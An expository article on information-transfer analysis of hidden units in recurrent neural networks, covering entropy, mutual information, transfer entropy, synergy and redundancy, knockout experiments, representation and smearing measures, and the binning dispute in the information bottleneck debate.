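# Information-transfer analysis of hidden units in recurrent neural networks

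## Recurrent networks and the measures of information

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a set of numbers, the values of its hidden units, forward from each step to the next. Together, the values at one time step make up the hidden state. Each input is available for only one step, so any information about it that affects a later output must pass through the hidden state. Engineers use recurrent networks for inputs that vary in length, as in speech recognition and machine translation.

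Information-transfer analysis is a family of methods for finding which hidden units hold which facts. It measures, in bits, how much information a unit or set of units carries about an input, an output or another unit. *Identifying Information-Transfer Nodes in a Recurrent Neural Network Reveals Dynamic Representations* (Hintze, Najam and Schossau, 2025) studies networks with 12 hidden units. In one task, a network receives three bits and must output them after a delay. In another, it receives sensor readings of a moving block and must later classify the block as large or small, bright or dark, and moving left or right. The trained networks reach at least 98% accuracy, so the hidden units together hold all three facts, and the analysis is used to find which units hold each one.

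Inspecting hidden units one by one may not show where a network stores a fact. One unit can carry two facts. Hintze and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a unit with the values −1.0, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.0, whose sign encodes brightness and whose distance from zero encodes size. A single fact can also be spread across several units, and twelve units form 4,095 non-empty sets that might hold it.

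### How a recurrent network keeps what it has seen

The simplest recurrent network updates its hidden state by the rule

h(t+1) = tanh(W h(t) + U x(t) + b)

Here h(t) is the list of hidden-unit values at time t, x(t) is the input, and W, U and b are numbers that training adjusts. Each row of W holds the weights from all the current hidden units to one unit at the next step. The tanh function keeps the result between −1 and 1.

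*Finding Structure in Time* (Elman, 1990) described an early network of this type, in which a layer of "context" units stores a copy of the hidden state and feeds it back at the next step. Elman's first test used a stream of 3,000 bits in which every third bit was the exclusive or (XOR) of the two before it, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. The network had two hidden units and had to predict the next bit. After 600 passes through the stream, its error dropped at every third bit, the only place where prediction is possible. One hidden unit had become highly active when the inputs repeated and the other when they alternated. Both units responded to a relation between bits, which someone looking for a unit that stores the last bit would not expect.

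Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that every unit in this simple design gets a new value at every step. The network therefore keeps old information only if the weights in W reproduce it each time. For example, a unit that feeds only into itself with a weight of 2, and receives no further input, settles near 0.96 or −0.96, depending on the sign it started with, so it holds one bit for as long as the network runs. With a weight of 0.5, a starting value of 1 falls to 0.46, then 0.23, then 0.11. The weights in W can also move information to a different unit at each step.

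Later designs add gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network computes at each step and uses as multipliers. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues, 2014) introduced the gated recurrent unit, or GRU, which has two gates. The update gate sets how much of a unit's old value and how much of a newly computed candidate go into its next value. The reset gate sets how much of the old hidden state is used to compute the candidate. (A high update gate keeps the old value in the formula of Cho and colleagues but replaces it in that of Chung and colleagues.) Each unit has its own gates, so some units can specialise in recent inputs and others in old ones.

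The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and keeps its memory in a separate place. Each unit has a cell value c alongside its hidden value h:

c(t+1) = f · c(t) + i · g

h(t+1) = o · tanh(c(t+1))

The forget gate f scales the old cell value, the input gate i scales the new content g, and the output gate o controls how much of the cell value appears in the hidden value. An LSTM therefore passes two states to the next step, the cell state and the hidden state, and the *LSTM* reference page for PyTorch, a widely used software library, lists both among the function's outputs. When the output gate is near 0, the hidden value is near 0 whatever the cell contains, so a recording of hidden values alone can miss information that is still stored in the cell state. The two states also differ in scale, since a hidden value stays between −1 and 1 while a cell value can grow by almost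 1 at every step.

### Entropy and the measures built on it

The entropy of a variable X is the uncertainty about its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

For a fair bit, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the sum is ½ + ½ = 1 bit. Two independent fair bits have four equally likely states and an entropy of 2 bits. A unit that never changes has an entropy of 0. In practice, the probabilities are estimated by counting how often each state occurs. *Information Fragmentation, Encryption and Information Flow in Complex Biological Networks* (Bohm, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a week with four rainy days, two snowy ones and one sunny one. The estimated probabilities are 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, so the entropy is about 1.38 bits.

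Mutual information is the uncertainty about one variable that disappears when one learns the other:

I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) − H(X,Y)

The last term is the entropy of the pair treated as a single variable. Bohm and colleagues illustrate it with the two faces of a tossed coin. Each face has 1 bit of entropy, but the pair has only two possible states and so also has 1 bit. The faces therefore share 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. Two separate coins have 2 bits as a pair, so they share 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 bits. The hypothetical block-watching unit with four values has 2 bits of entropy if size and brightness are independent fair bits, and it shares 1 bit with each. Mutual information has no direction, since I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X), and a high value does not show which variable influenced the other or whether either did.

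Conditional mutual information is what X and Z still share for an observer who already knows Y:

I(X;Z|Y) = H(X,Y) + H(Z,Y) − H(Y) − H(X,Y,Z)

If X, Y and Z are all the same fair bit, I(X;Z|Y) = 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0, because Y already determines Z. Conditioning on Y has the opposite effect in Elman's stream. Let X and Y be the first two bits of a triple and Z the third, which is their XOR. Z is 1 half the time whatever X is, so I(X;Z) = 0. An observer who knows Y can work out Z exactly from X, so I(X;Z|Y) = 2 + 2 − 1 − 2 = 1 bit.

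Subtracting the conditional quantity from the plain one gives the three-way shared information:

I(X;Z;Y) = I(X;Z) − I(X;Z|Y)

For three identical bits this is 1 − 0 = 1. For Elman's triple it is 0 − 1 = −1. The negative value means that learning Y has revealed a dependence between X and Z that was invisible before. The value is the same whichever of the three variables is used as Y. Its sign varies with the author's convention, however, so readers comparing papers need to check which one is used. Timme, Alford and colleagues (2011), in *Multivariate information measures*, list both "co-information", which for three variables is the quantity above, and the older "interaction information", which is its negative.

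### The copy pair and the XOR pair

Two toy cases illustrate these measures. In each, the network must keep a fair bit S and has two hidden units, A and B. In the copy pair, both units equal S. In the XOR pair, A is a random fair bit R, independent of S, and B is S XOR R. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, use the copy pair as their standard case of redundancy, where several units hold the same information, and the XOR pair as their standard case of synergy, where the information is available only from several units together.

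| Quantity, in bits | Copy pair | XOR pair |
|---|---|---|
| I(S;A), from A alone | 1 | 0 |
| I(S;B), from B alone | 1 | 0 |
| I(S;A,B), from both together | 1 | 1 |
| I(S;A given B) | 0 | 1 |
| I(S;A;B), three-way | 1 | −1 |

The zeros in the XOR column hold for B even though B is computed from S, because R flips S at random half the time. B is therefore 1 with probability ½ whether S is 0 or 1, and the pair (S,B) has four equally likely states. Only an observer with both units can undo the flip, because A XOR B = R XOR S XOR R = S. Bohm and colleagues identify this as the one-time pad of cryptography and call such storage encryption. Either unit can count as the key and the other as the message.

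Adding up single-unit scores therefore fails in both directions. The copy pair scores 2 bits for a fact worth 1, and the XOR pair scores 0. The three-way term is exactly the correction:

I(S;A,B) = I(S;A) + I(S;B) − I(S;A;B)

The three-way term works as a gauge of redundancy against synergy for the two toy pairs, which are pure cases, but it can mislead in other cases. Suppose the fact to be kept has four equally likely values, and A holds one binary digit of it and B the other. Each unit provides 1 bit and both together provide 2, so the three-way term is 0, although both units matter and neither repeats the other. Timme and colleagues work through this case and another in which the fact is A AND B for independent fair bits A and B. There each unit provides 0.311 bits, both together provide 0.811, and the three-way term is −0.189. By Williams and Beer's method, this value is the net of 0.311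 bits of redundancy and 0.5 bits of synergy. Bohm and colleagues reject that method, arguing that the "specific information" it relies on is not additive, so the sizes of the two parts are in dispute.

With more units, the sign of the shared information no longer distinguishes redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer compare three units that are all copies of S with three units whose joint XOR is S. The first arrangement is completely redundant and the second completely synergistic, yet the four-way shared information is +1 bit for both.

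### What a unit carries and what the network needs

A map of mutual information shows whether each unit carries information about S. It does not show whether the unit passes that information on to other units or to the output, or whether the network needs the unit to perform its task. These three questions are easy to confuse, and their answers can differ even in a network of two units.

*Carrying.* *Multiway Multislice PHATE* (2024), a paper on visualising hidden states over the course of training, computes the mutual information between each hidden unit and the correct label, then averages it over the units. The paper correctly describes this measure of carrying as showing how much label information is present "regardless of whether the trained classifier exploits it". The average rises during training and is higher late in the sequence, in agreement with the paper's other tests. It does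 not capture the total information in the hidden state, however, because it misses information that units carry only jointly. For the XOR pair, the average would be 0 even though the hidden state contains all of S.

A hidden unit can share information with the output without passing any on. If the output depends only on A in the copy pair, and every weight leading out of B is zero, B still shares a full bit with S and a full bit with the output, and the three-way information between S, B and the output is also 1 bit. Hintze and Adami (2023), in *Detecting Information Relays in Deep Neural Networks*, warn about inert units that copy a working unit without contributing, and expect them to be more common in recurrent networks than in the simple layered ones they studied. Some measures are meant to detect whether units pass information on. Transfer entropy, introduced in 2000, measures how much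 the past of one unit improves a prediction of another unit's next state that already uses the second unit's own past. Relay information measures what the input, the output and a chosen set of units share, given the state of the remaining units. But A and B have identical values at every moment in this example, so no statistic computed from those values can show which of them drives the output, and finding out requires inspecting the weights or intervening on the network.

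A knockout is the standard way to test whether a network needs a unit. The experimenter disables one or more units and measures how much performance the network loses, much as a geneticist disables a gene and observes the organism. Disabling a unit is less clearly defined than disabling a gene, and Hintze and Adami consider several ways to do it. Replacing the unit's value with a random one makes the unit noisy but doesn't remove it, because the random value still travels through the network. Replacing it with a constant such as 1.0 gives an arbitrary result. If the unit was always at 1.0, nothing changes and the unit appears to have no function, while a constant of −1.0 might ruin the output. They choose 0.0, which has the same effect as cutting the unit's connections, but concede that this can also have unwanted effects.

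The toy pairs show that the effect of a knockout can differ greatly from what the information score suggests. In the XOR pair, suppose the output is A XOR B. Setting either unit to 0 leaves the output equal to the other unit, which is right half the time, no better than guessing. The network needs both units, although each alone carries 0 bits about S. In the copy pair, suppose the output is 1 whenever at least one unit is 1. Knocking out either unit does not reduce accuracy, although each carries the whole bit, while knocking out both reduces the network to guessing. Redundant information protects a network only if the readout can use the remaining copy. If the output is instead 1 only when both units are 1, the intact network still answers perfectly and the copy column of the table stays the same, but knocking out either unit fixes the output at 0.

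A knockout can also impair a network when the removed unit carries no information. A unit stuck at 1 has zero entropy, so it carries no information about S, either alone or in combination with other units. But if the output unit needs that constant 1 to reach its threshold, setting the stuck unit to 0 stops the output unit from reaching it. The impairment shows that the computation depended on the unit's value, but not that the unit carried information about S.

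In a recurrent network, the timing of a knockout matters because a unit set to 0 at one step gets a new value at the next. If another unit holds the same information, the weights may restore it. Disturbances also spread through the weights, since every unit feeds into every other. Hintze and colleagues set whole groups of units to 0.0 instead of adding noise to single ones, partly because noise of a given size affects an unbounded LSTM cell differently than a unit bounded between −1 and 1. They apply the knockout at the time step after the last informative input, when the network has received everything it needs for its answer.

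## Transfer entropy and the first measurements on hidden units, 2000 to 2018

Two hidden units that follow the same input share information even when no weight connects them. Mutual information cannot distinguish this shared history from a signal that one unit passes to the other. Time-delayed mutual information, which compares one unit's current value with the other's next value, adds a direction, but shared history also produces correlations across a delay. Schreiber proposed transfer entropy as a remedy in *Measuring Information Transfer* (2000). It measures only the information that a source adds to a prediction made from the target's own past.

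### The formula and Granger causality

For a source X and a target Y, transfer entropy is

T(X→Y) = Σ p(y′, y, x) log₂ [ p(y′|y, x) / p(y′|y) ]

Here y′ is the target's next value, y is its recent past, x is the source's recent past, and the sum runs over all their combinations. The analyst chooses how many past steps to include. If the source adds nothing to the prediction, the two probabilities are equal and the logarithm is 0. The formula is the conditional mutual information I(Y′;X|Y), and its value changes when source and target swap places.

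One of Schreiber's tests used a chain of 100 elements. Each element computed its next value from its own value and that of the neighbour on one side, so information could travel in only one direction. At one coupling strength, the chain settled into a regular alternation. The mutual information between neighbours was then 1 bit, although the chain neither produced nor exchanged information. Transfer entropy was 0 because each element's own past predicted its next state. Transfer entropy against the direction of the coupling was consistent with 0 at every coupling strength.

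Economists had long used a similar idea called Granger causality. They fit one linear regression that predicts the target from its own past and another that adds the source's past, then take the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first error variance to the second. Barnett, Barrett and Seth proved in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables* (2009) that for jointly Gaussian variables this number is exactly twice the transfer entropy, if both use natural logarithms. If adding the source's past halves the error variance, Granger causality is ln 2, or about 0.69, and transfer entropy is about 0.35 nats, which equals 0.5 bits.

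Correlation between units can lower both Granger causality and transfer entropy. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (2026) derives this reduction for Granger causality and extends it to transfer entropy through the equivalence of the two measures for Gaussian variables. For example, suppose the source and noise are Gaussian, the target's next value is the source's current value plus independent noise of equal variance, and transfer entropy uses one past step of each unit. If the source takes a fresh random value at every step, transfer entropy is 0.5 bits. If successive source values have a correlation of 0.99, transfer entropy falls to about 0.3 bits, even though the connection is the same, because the target's own past already contains much of the information in the source's current value. Hidden units that share many inputs tend to have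 correlated values, so low scores between them are weak evidence of a weak connection.

### A copied source and an XOR of two sources

Let X be a stream of fair random bits, and let Y copy it one step later. Given only Y's past, each possible next value of Y has probability ½, and also knowing X's latest bit raises the probability of the correct value to 1. Every term of the sum therefore contains log₂(1/½) = 1, so T(X→Y) is 1 bit. In the other direction, Y's past contains only older bits of X, which do not help predict its next bit, so T(Y→X) is 0.

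Let X and Y be independent random streams, and let a third unit Z take the value X XOR Y one step later. As with the bits in Elman's stream, neither source alone helps to predict the result, so T(X→Z) and T(Y→Z) are both 0. Together the sources predict Z perfectly, so their joint transfer entropy is 1 bit. The transfer entropy from X to Z is also 1 bit when conditioned on Y's past as well as Z's, and so is the transfer entropy from Y to Z when conditioned on X's past as well as Z's. Adding these two conditional transfer entropies gives 2 bits, although Z holds only 1.

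Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, avoid the double counting by adding the sources one at a time. In a deterministic system, the entropy of the target's next value is the sum of three parts: what the target's own past predicts, which they call active information storage; what the first source adds; and what the second source adds given the first. For Z, the three parts are 0, 0 and 1 bit. The total is correct, but the method credits the whole bit to whichever source the analyst puts second.

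### Storage and transfer in random networks

In *Information processing in echo state networks at the edge of chaos* (2011), Boedecker, Obst and colleagues applied active information storage and transfer entropy to recurrent networks. In an echo state network, the recurrent weights are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the weights from the hidden units to the output. Earlier work had found that such networks compute best near the border between stable dynamics, in which a small disturbance dies out, and chaotic dynamics, in which it grows. To find out why, Boedecker and colleagues measured storage and transfer at the level of single units.

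*Neuroevolution on the Edge of Chaos* (2017) reports a replication with random networks of 151 units, in which both quantities peaked at the border. The replication varied the spread of the recurrent weights in small increments and generated 10 networks for each value. Each network received an input sequence of 3,000 time steps, with the first 1,000 used only to let it settle.

The peak links the hidden layer's dynamics to its general computational capacity, but it cannot show which units matter for a task, because neither quantity involves the output.

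### Prediction, influence and cause

James, Barnett and Crutchfield (2015), in *Information Flows?*, argued that transfer entropy does not measure transfer. In their first example, X is a random stream and the next value of the target, Y, is the XOR of the current values of X and Y. T(X→Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a target that copies its source. But X alone does not help predict Y's next value, and an analyst who started with X's past and then added Y's would attribute the whole bit to Y. The paper reserves the word "flow" for information in the target that comes solely from the source's past. By that definition, no information flows from X to Y here, so transfer entropy overstates the flow. In the second example, the target is the XOR of two sources. The transfer entropy from each source is 0, so it misses a real influence.

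They trace both errors to the belief that conditioning works like subtraction. Conditioning on the target's past removes information that the source and the target's past both contain, but it also adds information that appears only when the two are combined. Schreiber tested another case where this happens, a chain of weakly coupled elements with each value reduced to one bit. Time-delayed mutual information was 0, and only transfer entropy detected the coupling. The probabilities that Schreiber derived for this chain are those of a noisy XOR. The coupling makes an element's next bit slightly more likely to equal the XOR of its own current bit and its neighbour's. Transfer entropy detected this real connection entirely through this added information, which James, Barnett and Crutchfield refuse to call flow.

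They accept transfer entropy as a measure of reduced uncertainty but are concerned about diagrams that draw an arrow between two units wherever the score is positive. When one unit computes the XOR of two others, such a diagram shows no arrows among the three. When X drives Z and Z drives Y, it shows an arrow from X to Y, although the two are not directly connected. Causation entropy, a variant that also conditions on Z's past, removes this false arrow, but in the XOR case it assigns the full bit to each source.

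Transfer entropy does not measure causal effect, which concerns what would happen to the target if someone changed the source. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, based a measure on such interventions. To compute it, one sets the source to each of its values, holds other chosen variables fixed, and calculates how many bits of information the target then carries about the source's setting. They compare two pairs of units that always start in opposite states. In the first pair, each unit copies the other at every step. In the second, each unit inverts its own value and ignores the other. Both pairs alternate between (0,1) and (1,0), so their recordings are identical and transfer entropy is 0 for both. The interventional measure is 1 bit for the first pair and 0 for the second.

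Two hidden units in a recurrent network could store a bit by copying each other. During the delay, each unit's own past predicts its next value, so the transfer entropy between them is 0. Yet if either connection were cut and the unit that lost its input went to 0, the memory would be gone within two steps. Transfer entropy is therefore a poor guide to the connections that maintain a stored value in tasks with a delay.

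Lizier and Prokopenko measured a similar contrast in a cellular automaton, a row of binary cells in which each cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under the rule they studied, small disturbances called gliders travel across a background that repeats every four steps. Transfer entropy, calculated with a history of 16 steps, was high along the gliders and close to 0 in the background. Interventional flow was about as strong in the background as in the gliders, because changing a neighbour would have changed the cell in either place.

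The average interventional flow from the left-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits. Transfer entropy conditioned on the other neighbour was 0.193 bits with the 16-step history, but 0.521 bits with a one-step history, which covers everything that directly affects a cell. A measure computed from recordings can therefore come very close to a causal one if the analyst conditions on the right causes and the recordings include the relevant combinations of their states. Lizier and Prokopenko recommend identifying causal sources by intervention where possible, then using transfer entropy to study information transfer along those connections. This is practical in an artificial network because the weights identify every possible direct source and an experimenter can set any unit to any value.

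Interventional measures also have a weakness, because they depend on how a system reacts to states it may never enter. In another of Ay and Polani's examples, two units always agree, and an output unit copies the first of them. In a second version, the output copies the first unit when the two agree but is random when they disagree. The two versions behave identically unless someone intervenes, yet the flow from the first unit to the output, with the second unit held fixed, is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. Knockouts carry the same risk, since setting a unit to 0 can create a hidden state that the network would never otherwise produce. In *Quantifying Causal Influences*, Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2013) still described the size of a causal influence as a nontrivial question and proposed postulates for measuring it.

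### Intrinsic, shared and synergistic flow

In *Modes of Information Flow*, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues (2026) turned the critique into a method, first circulated in 2018, that divides flow into three parts. Intrinsic flow is what the source's past predicts about the target that the target's own past does not. Shared flow is what either past predicts, for example because the two units are synchronised. Synergistic flow is what the two pasts predict only in combination. Time-delayed mutual information is the sum of the intrinsic and shared parts, and transfer entropy is the sum of the intrinsic and synergistic parts, so subtracting a separate estimate of the intrinsic part from each measure gives the other two parts.

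That estimate comes from cryptography. The source's past and the target's present play two parties who want to agree on a secret key, and the target's past plays an eavesdropper. Intrinsic flow is the rate at which the two parties can produce a key that the eavesdropper does not know. Since this rate is not directly computable, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues replace it with an upper bound called intrinsic mutual information:

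min I(X;Y′|Ȳ)

The minimum is taken over all ways of degrading the target's past Y into a noisier version Ȳ. Leaving Y intact gives transfer entropy, and erasing it gives time-delayed mutual information, so the intrinsic part cannot exceed either.

| Target's next value | Delayed mutual information | Transfer entropy | Intrinsic | Shared | Synergistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of a random source | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
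| Inverse of source and target, which are synchronised | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Source XOR target | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Source AND target | 0.311 | 0.5 | 0.311 | 0 | 0.189 |

All values are in bits, and the last two rows assume that the source and the target's past are independent fair bits. The method distinguishes the copy from the XOR, which transfer entropy alone does not. The interpretation of the AND row is less settled, because the 0.311 bits that this method counts as intrinsic flow are redundancy in Williams and Beer's decomposition.

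The size of the synergistic part also depends on how much history the analyst includes. For two coupled chaotic maps, James, Masante Ayala and colleagues found at most 0.025 bits of synergistic flow with one past step and 0.16 bits with three, while the peak of the intrinsic flow stayed between about 0.10 and 0.13 bits. They also acknowledge later work showing that statistical tests based on the intrinsic measure produce more false positives than tests based on transfer entropy. They advise using transfer entropy to test whether flow exists and the intrinsic measure to quantify its strength.

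The method has two further limits when applied to hidden units. In a system with more than two components, the eavesdropper should have the past of every component except the source, but the method approximates this with the target's past alone. In a network of 12 units, it could therefore count flow that passes through a third unit as intrinsic. Synergy can also appear when the source has no influence on the target. Suppose the target's next value copies an unrecorded unit D, and its current value is X XOR D. The next value then equals the XOR of X and the target's current value, so T(X→Y) is 1 bit although X has no effect on that next value. If an analyst records an LSTM's hidden values but not its cell values, the cell values could play the role of D.

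### What memory adds to the sensors

Christoph Adami's group took a different approach and compared the contents of memory with the outside world. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami proposed a measure of representation, R, in 2013. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, define it as

R = I(W;B|S) = I(W;B) − I(W;B;S)

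W stands for features of the environment, B for the values of the hidden units (the "brain") and S for the current sensor readings. Suppose a network must track whether a falling block is to its left. If the sensors show this and a hidden unit merely repeats it, R is 0. If the sensors are blank but the unit still holds the answer from an earlier step, R is 1 bit. R thus measures what the hidden units store or infer about the environment beyond what the sensors currently show.

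Like transfer entropy, R can include synergy, in this case between the hidden units and the sensors. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami report that the three-way term in the formula is mostly negative, so knowing the sensor readings usually makes the hidden state more informative about the world.

The 2018 study applied R to an agent that moves left and right beneath falling blocks. The agent is six cells wide and has two sensors at each end, with a blind gap between them. It must catch blocks two cells wide and avoid blocks four cells wide. The blocks also drift sideways, so the agent has to observe one over several steps before it can decide. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami compared three controllers: a simple recurrent network, an LSTM and a Markov Brain, which is a network of logic gates that read and write binary values. Each had 10 hidden units, and the LSTM also had 10 cell values. An evolutionary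 algorithm optimised all three by mutation and selection, in 400 separate populations per type over 10,000 generations. On all 64 starting conditions, 154 Markov Brains, 130 simple recurrent networks and 64 LSTMs scored perfectly. The study analysed where these controllers stored information.

R rose over the generations in the networks that reached a perfect score, but in the 2013 work it had changed only slightly in simple recurrent networks. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami suggest that recurrence by itself preserves some information about the environment, which evolution must then put to use. If so, a substantial R in a recurrent network is not evidence that the network has learned to act on that information.

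### The origin of smearing

To find out where the information sat, Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami computed R separately for each unit i and each of three concepts j: the block's size, its direction and whether it was to the left or right. This gives a table M with one row per concept and one column per unit. They then defined smearing in two ways:

S_N = Σ over units i, Σ over pairs of concepts j and k, min(M_ji, M_ki)

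S_C = Σ over concepts j, Σ over pairs of units i and k, min(M_ji, M_jk)

S_N measures how much concepts overlap within single units, and S_C measures how much single concepts spread across several units. (The paper's prose swaps the two labels relative to its formulas.) In the paper's worked example, a unit holds 0.2 bits about direction, 0.3 about size and 0.5 about location. The smaller value in each of the three pairs is 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3, and these add up to the unit's contribution to S_N, 0.7. A unit that carries only one concept contributes 0.

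Markov Brains had the least smearing by both measures, LSTMs came next and simple recurrent networks had the most. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami suggest that the difference comes from connectivity. A logic gate in a Markov Brain connects to only a few units, and evolution can change which ones, whereas in the other two designs nearly everything connects to everything else.

The scores can miss information that is spread across units. With the sensors silent, the copy pair has an S_C of 1, but the XOR pair has an S_C of 0 even though its bit is spread over two units as thoroughly as possible. The scores also grow with the amount of information, so doubling every entry in M doubles both scores without changing the pattern. Finally, the comparison is between binary units and continuous-valued units, whose entropies depend on how the values are binned.

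Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami also replaced sensor readings with random bits at increasing rates. Markov Brains lost the least performance and simple recurrent networks the most, and they conclude that smeared representations make networks vulnerable to noise. The evidence for that link is weak because the trend line runs through only three points, the averages of three designs that differ in much besides smearing. A stronger test would vary smearing within one design and hold the rest constant. They note that all the networks were evolved, so networks trained by gradient descent, the usual method, might store information differently.

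### Training groups of units apart

Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025), in *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization*, divided the hidden units of a recurrent network into two equal groups. To separate the information in the groups, they added the mutual information between them to the loss minimised by gradient training. A second network estimated this mutual information by learning to distinguish real pairs of group states from shuffled ones. Training alternated between 20 steps for the estimator and one for the recurrent network.

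The first task was to hold two independent bits, each switched on or off by brief pulses. All 20 networks trained with the penalty succeeded, as did all 20 trained without it, and their errors did not differ significantly. The networks did differ in organisation, which was measured on an index that runs from 0, when both groups correlate equally with both outputs, to 1, when each group correlates with only one. Networks with the penalty averaged 0.62 and those without it 0.07. Training thus produced mixed storage by default, which worked as well as separate storage but made the networks harder to interpret.

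Despite the penalty, the recurrent weights failed to form two clear modules in 10 of the 20 runs. In a typical failure, one group handled both bits while the other had lost most of its connections and carried mostly noise, which also makes the mutual information between the groups low.

In a second task, a GRU network had to separate two chaotic signals that had been added together. When Tomoda and colleagues left out an additional penalty on large weights, the modularity of the units' activity stayed at 0.38, but the modularity of the recurrent weights dropped from 0.088 to 0.013. Two groups of units can therefore carry largely separate information while their recurrent connections remain mixed.

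Low mutual information between groups does not even guarantee that each group holds one of the facts. Suppose the two bits are S₁ and S₂, and the first group stores S₁ while the second stores S₁ XOR S₂. The groups are statistically independent, so the penalty is 0, but recovering S₂ requires both groups. The outputs in these experiments were weighted sums of the units, which cannot undo an XOR, so this arrangement would have failed the task. A network with a more powerful readout could use it, and Tomoda and colleagues' penalty would not prevent it. Knocking out one group at a time would reveal the arrangement, because losing either group would make S₂ unrecoverable.

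## What a bit means in a deterministic network, 2017 to 2019

The toy units in the earlier examples take only a few values, so their entropies can be calculated by counting. A trained hidden unit can take any value between −1 and 1, and the network is deterministic, so the same input sequence always produces the same hidden state. In such a network, almost every unit shares the maximum possible information with the input until an analyst rounds its values or adds noise to them. Researchers had noticed this before, but it became contentious between 2017 and 2019, during a debate over how layered networks learn.

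### Why every unit carries everything

When a network receives P different inputs equally often, a tanh unit takes a different value for each input under almost all choices of weights, because two values are equal only if their weighted sums are exactly equal. A reader with unlimited precision could therefore identify the input from this unit alone. The unit's mutual information with the input is log₂ P bits, the whole entropy of the input. The unit also carries full information about size, brightness and any other concept that the input determines. If the inputs vary continuously, the mutual information is infinite, as Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*.

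Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, checked this on a layered network with 4,096 equally likely inputs. When they calculated the information at full machine precision, it stayed at log₂ 4,096 = 12 bits in most layers throughout training. It fell only in the last and smallest layers, near the end of training, when some tanh values came so close to −1 or 1 that they rounded to the same number.

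The earlier example of a unit with a self-weight of 2 shows the same gap between exact and practical precision. The difference between runs started at 0.5 and 0.9 soon shrinks about sixfold per step. It never reaches zero in exact arithmetic, so the unit preserves its starting value forever. In 32-bit arithmetic, the difference vanishes after ten or eleven steps, and the unit preserves only the sign of its starting value.

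### The dispute over compression

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, trained a layered tanh network to sort 12-bit inputs into two classes. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and calculated how much information each layer shared with the input. This information rose early in training and then slowly fell. They called the fall compression and believed it was largely why the network did well on new data. This is the information bottleneck account of deep learning, in which a good layer keeps the information that predicts the label and discards the rest.

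But the exact value for such a network is constant, so the fall had to come from the binning. Saxe and colleagues showed how with a single tanh unit receiving a Gaussian input through one weight. When the weight is small, all values lie near 0 and occupy few bins. As it grows, the values spread out and the measured information rises. A very large weight pushes nearly every value close to −1 or 1, leaving two occupied bins and about 1 bit. The unit still has a different value for each input, but the bins no longer separate them. When they instead spaced the bins evenly along the weighted sum entering tanh, which places more bins near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the full network. It was also absent when they replaced tanh with the rectified linear function (ReLU), which has no upper limit.

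Lorenzen, Igel and Nielsen (2021) describe the exchange that followed in *Information Bottleneck*. During the public review of the critique by Saxe's group, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby replied that the critics did not know how to estimate mutual information, and presented a ReLU network that did compress. Saxe's group tried two other estimators and still found no compression in its ReLU networks.

Saxe and colleagues argue that a better estimator cannot settle the question, because the analyst adds the bins or noise to the network as an assumption. If a linear hidden unit has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, changing them to 0.1 and 10 leaves the output the same. But if the input is Gaussian with variance 1 and the analyst assumes noise of variance 1 on the hidden unit, this change reduces the measured information from 0.5 bits to 0.007 bits. A hidden unit with small values and large outgoing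 weights can therefore affect the output as much as any other unit, even though its measured information is close to zero.

Goldfeld and colleagues found that the fall in the binned measure reflects a real change in clustering rather than a loss of information. During training, a network tends to move inputs of the same class closer together, so more of them share a bin.

They also built networks in which mutual information is finite and meaningful, by adding Gaussian noise to every hidden unit during both training and use. A bit in such a network is a distinction that can still be made despite the noise. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.1 left the number of validation errors at about 50, the same as without noise. Errors rose to 86 at 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

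### A unit with four levels

The choice of bins can also change which concept a unit appears to hold. The four-valued unit of Hintze and colleagues, with brightness in its sign and size in its distance from zero, is an example. If the four combinations are equally likely, different bins give the following scores:

| Bins | Bits about brightness | Bits about size |
|---|---|---|
| Two, split at 0 | 1 | 0 |
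| Two, split at 0.5 | 0.311 | 0.311 |
| Three of equal width | 0.5 | 1 |
| Four, one per value | 1 | 1 |

A split at 0 groups −1 with −0.2, so a large dark block and a small dark one look the same. Three bins of equal width isolate −1 and 1 but merge −0.2 with 0.2, so they always show a block's size but show its brightness only if the block is large. An analyst using the split at 0 would label this a brightness unit, while one using the three bins would call it mainly a size unit.

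Finer bins do not necessarily give a better measure of the information the network uses. The networks of Hintze and colleagues compute each output from a weighted sum of the hidden units, and a weighted sum cannot be high for both −1 and 1 and low for the values between them. The output layer therefore cannot read size from this unit alone, although the unit has a full bit of information about size when measured with four bins. The recurrent weights could make that bit available to the output layer one step later, if one unit responded to values above 0.6, another to values below −0.6, and the output added the two.

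Hintze and Adami's relay method uses two levels per unit, so it would miss the size bit. Hintze and colleagues do not report how they binned the hidden values of their recurrent networks, so it is unclear whether their maps would show a unit like the one they describe.

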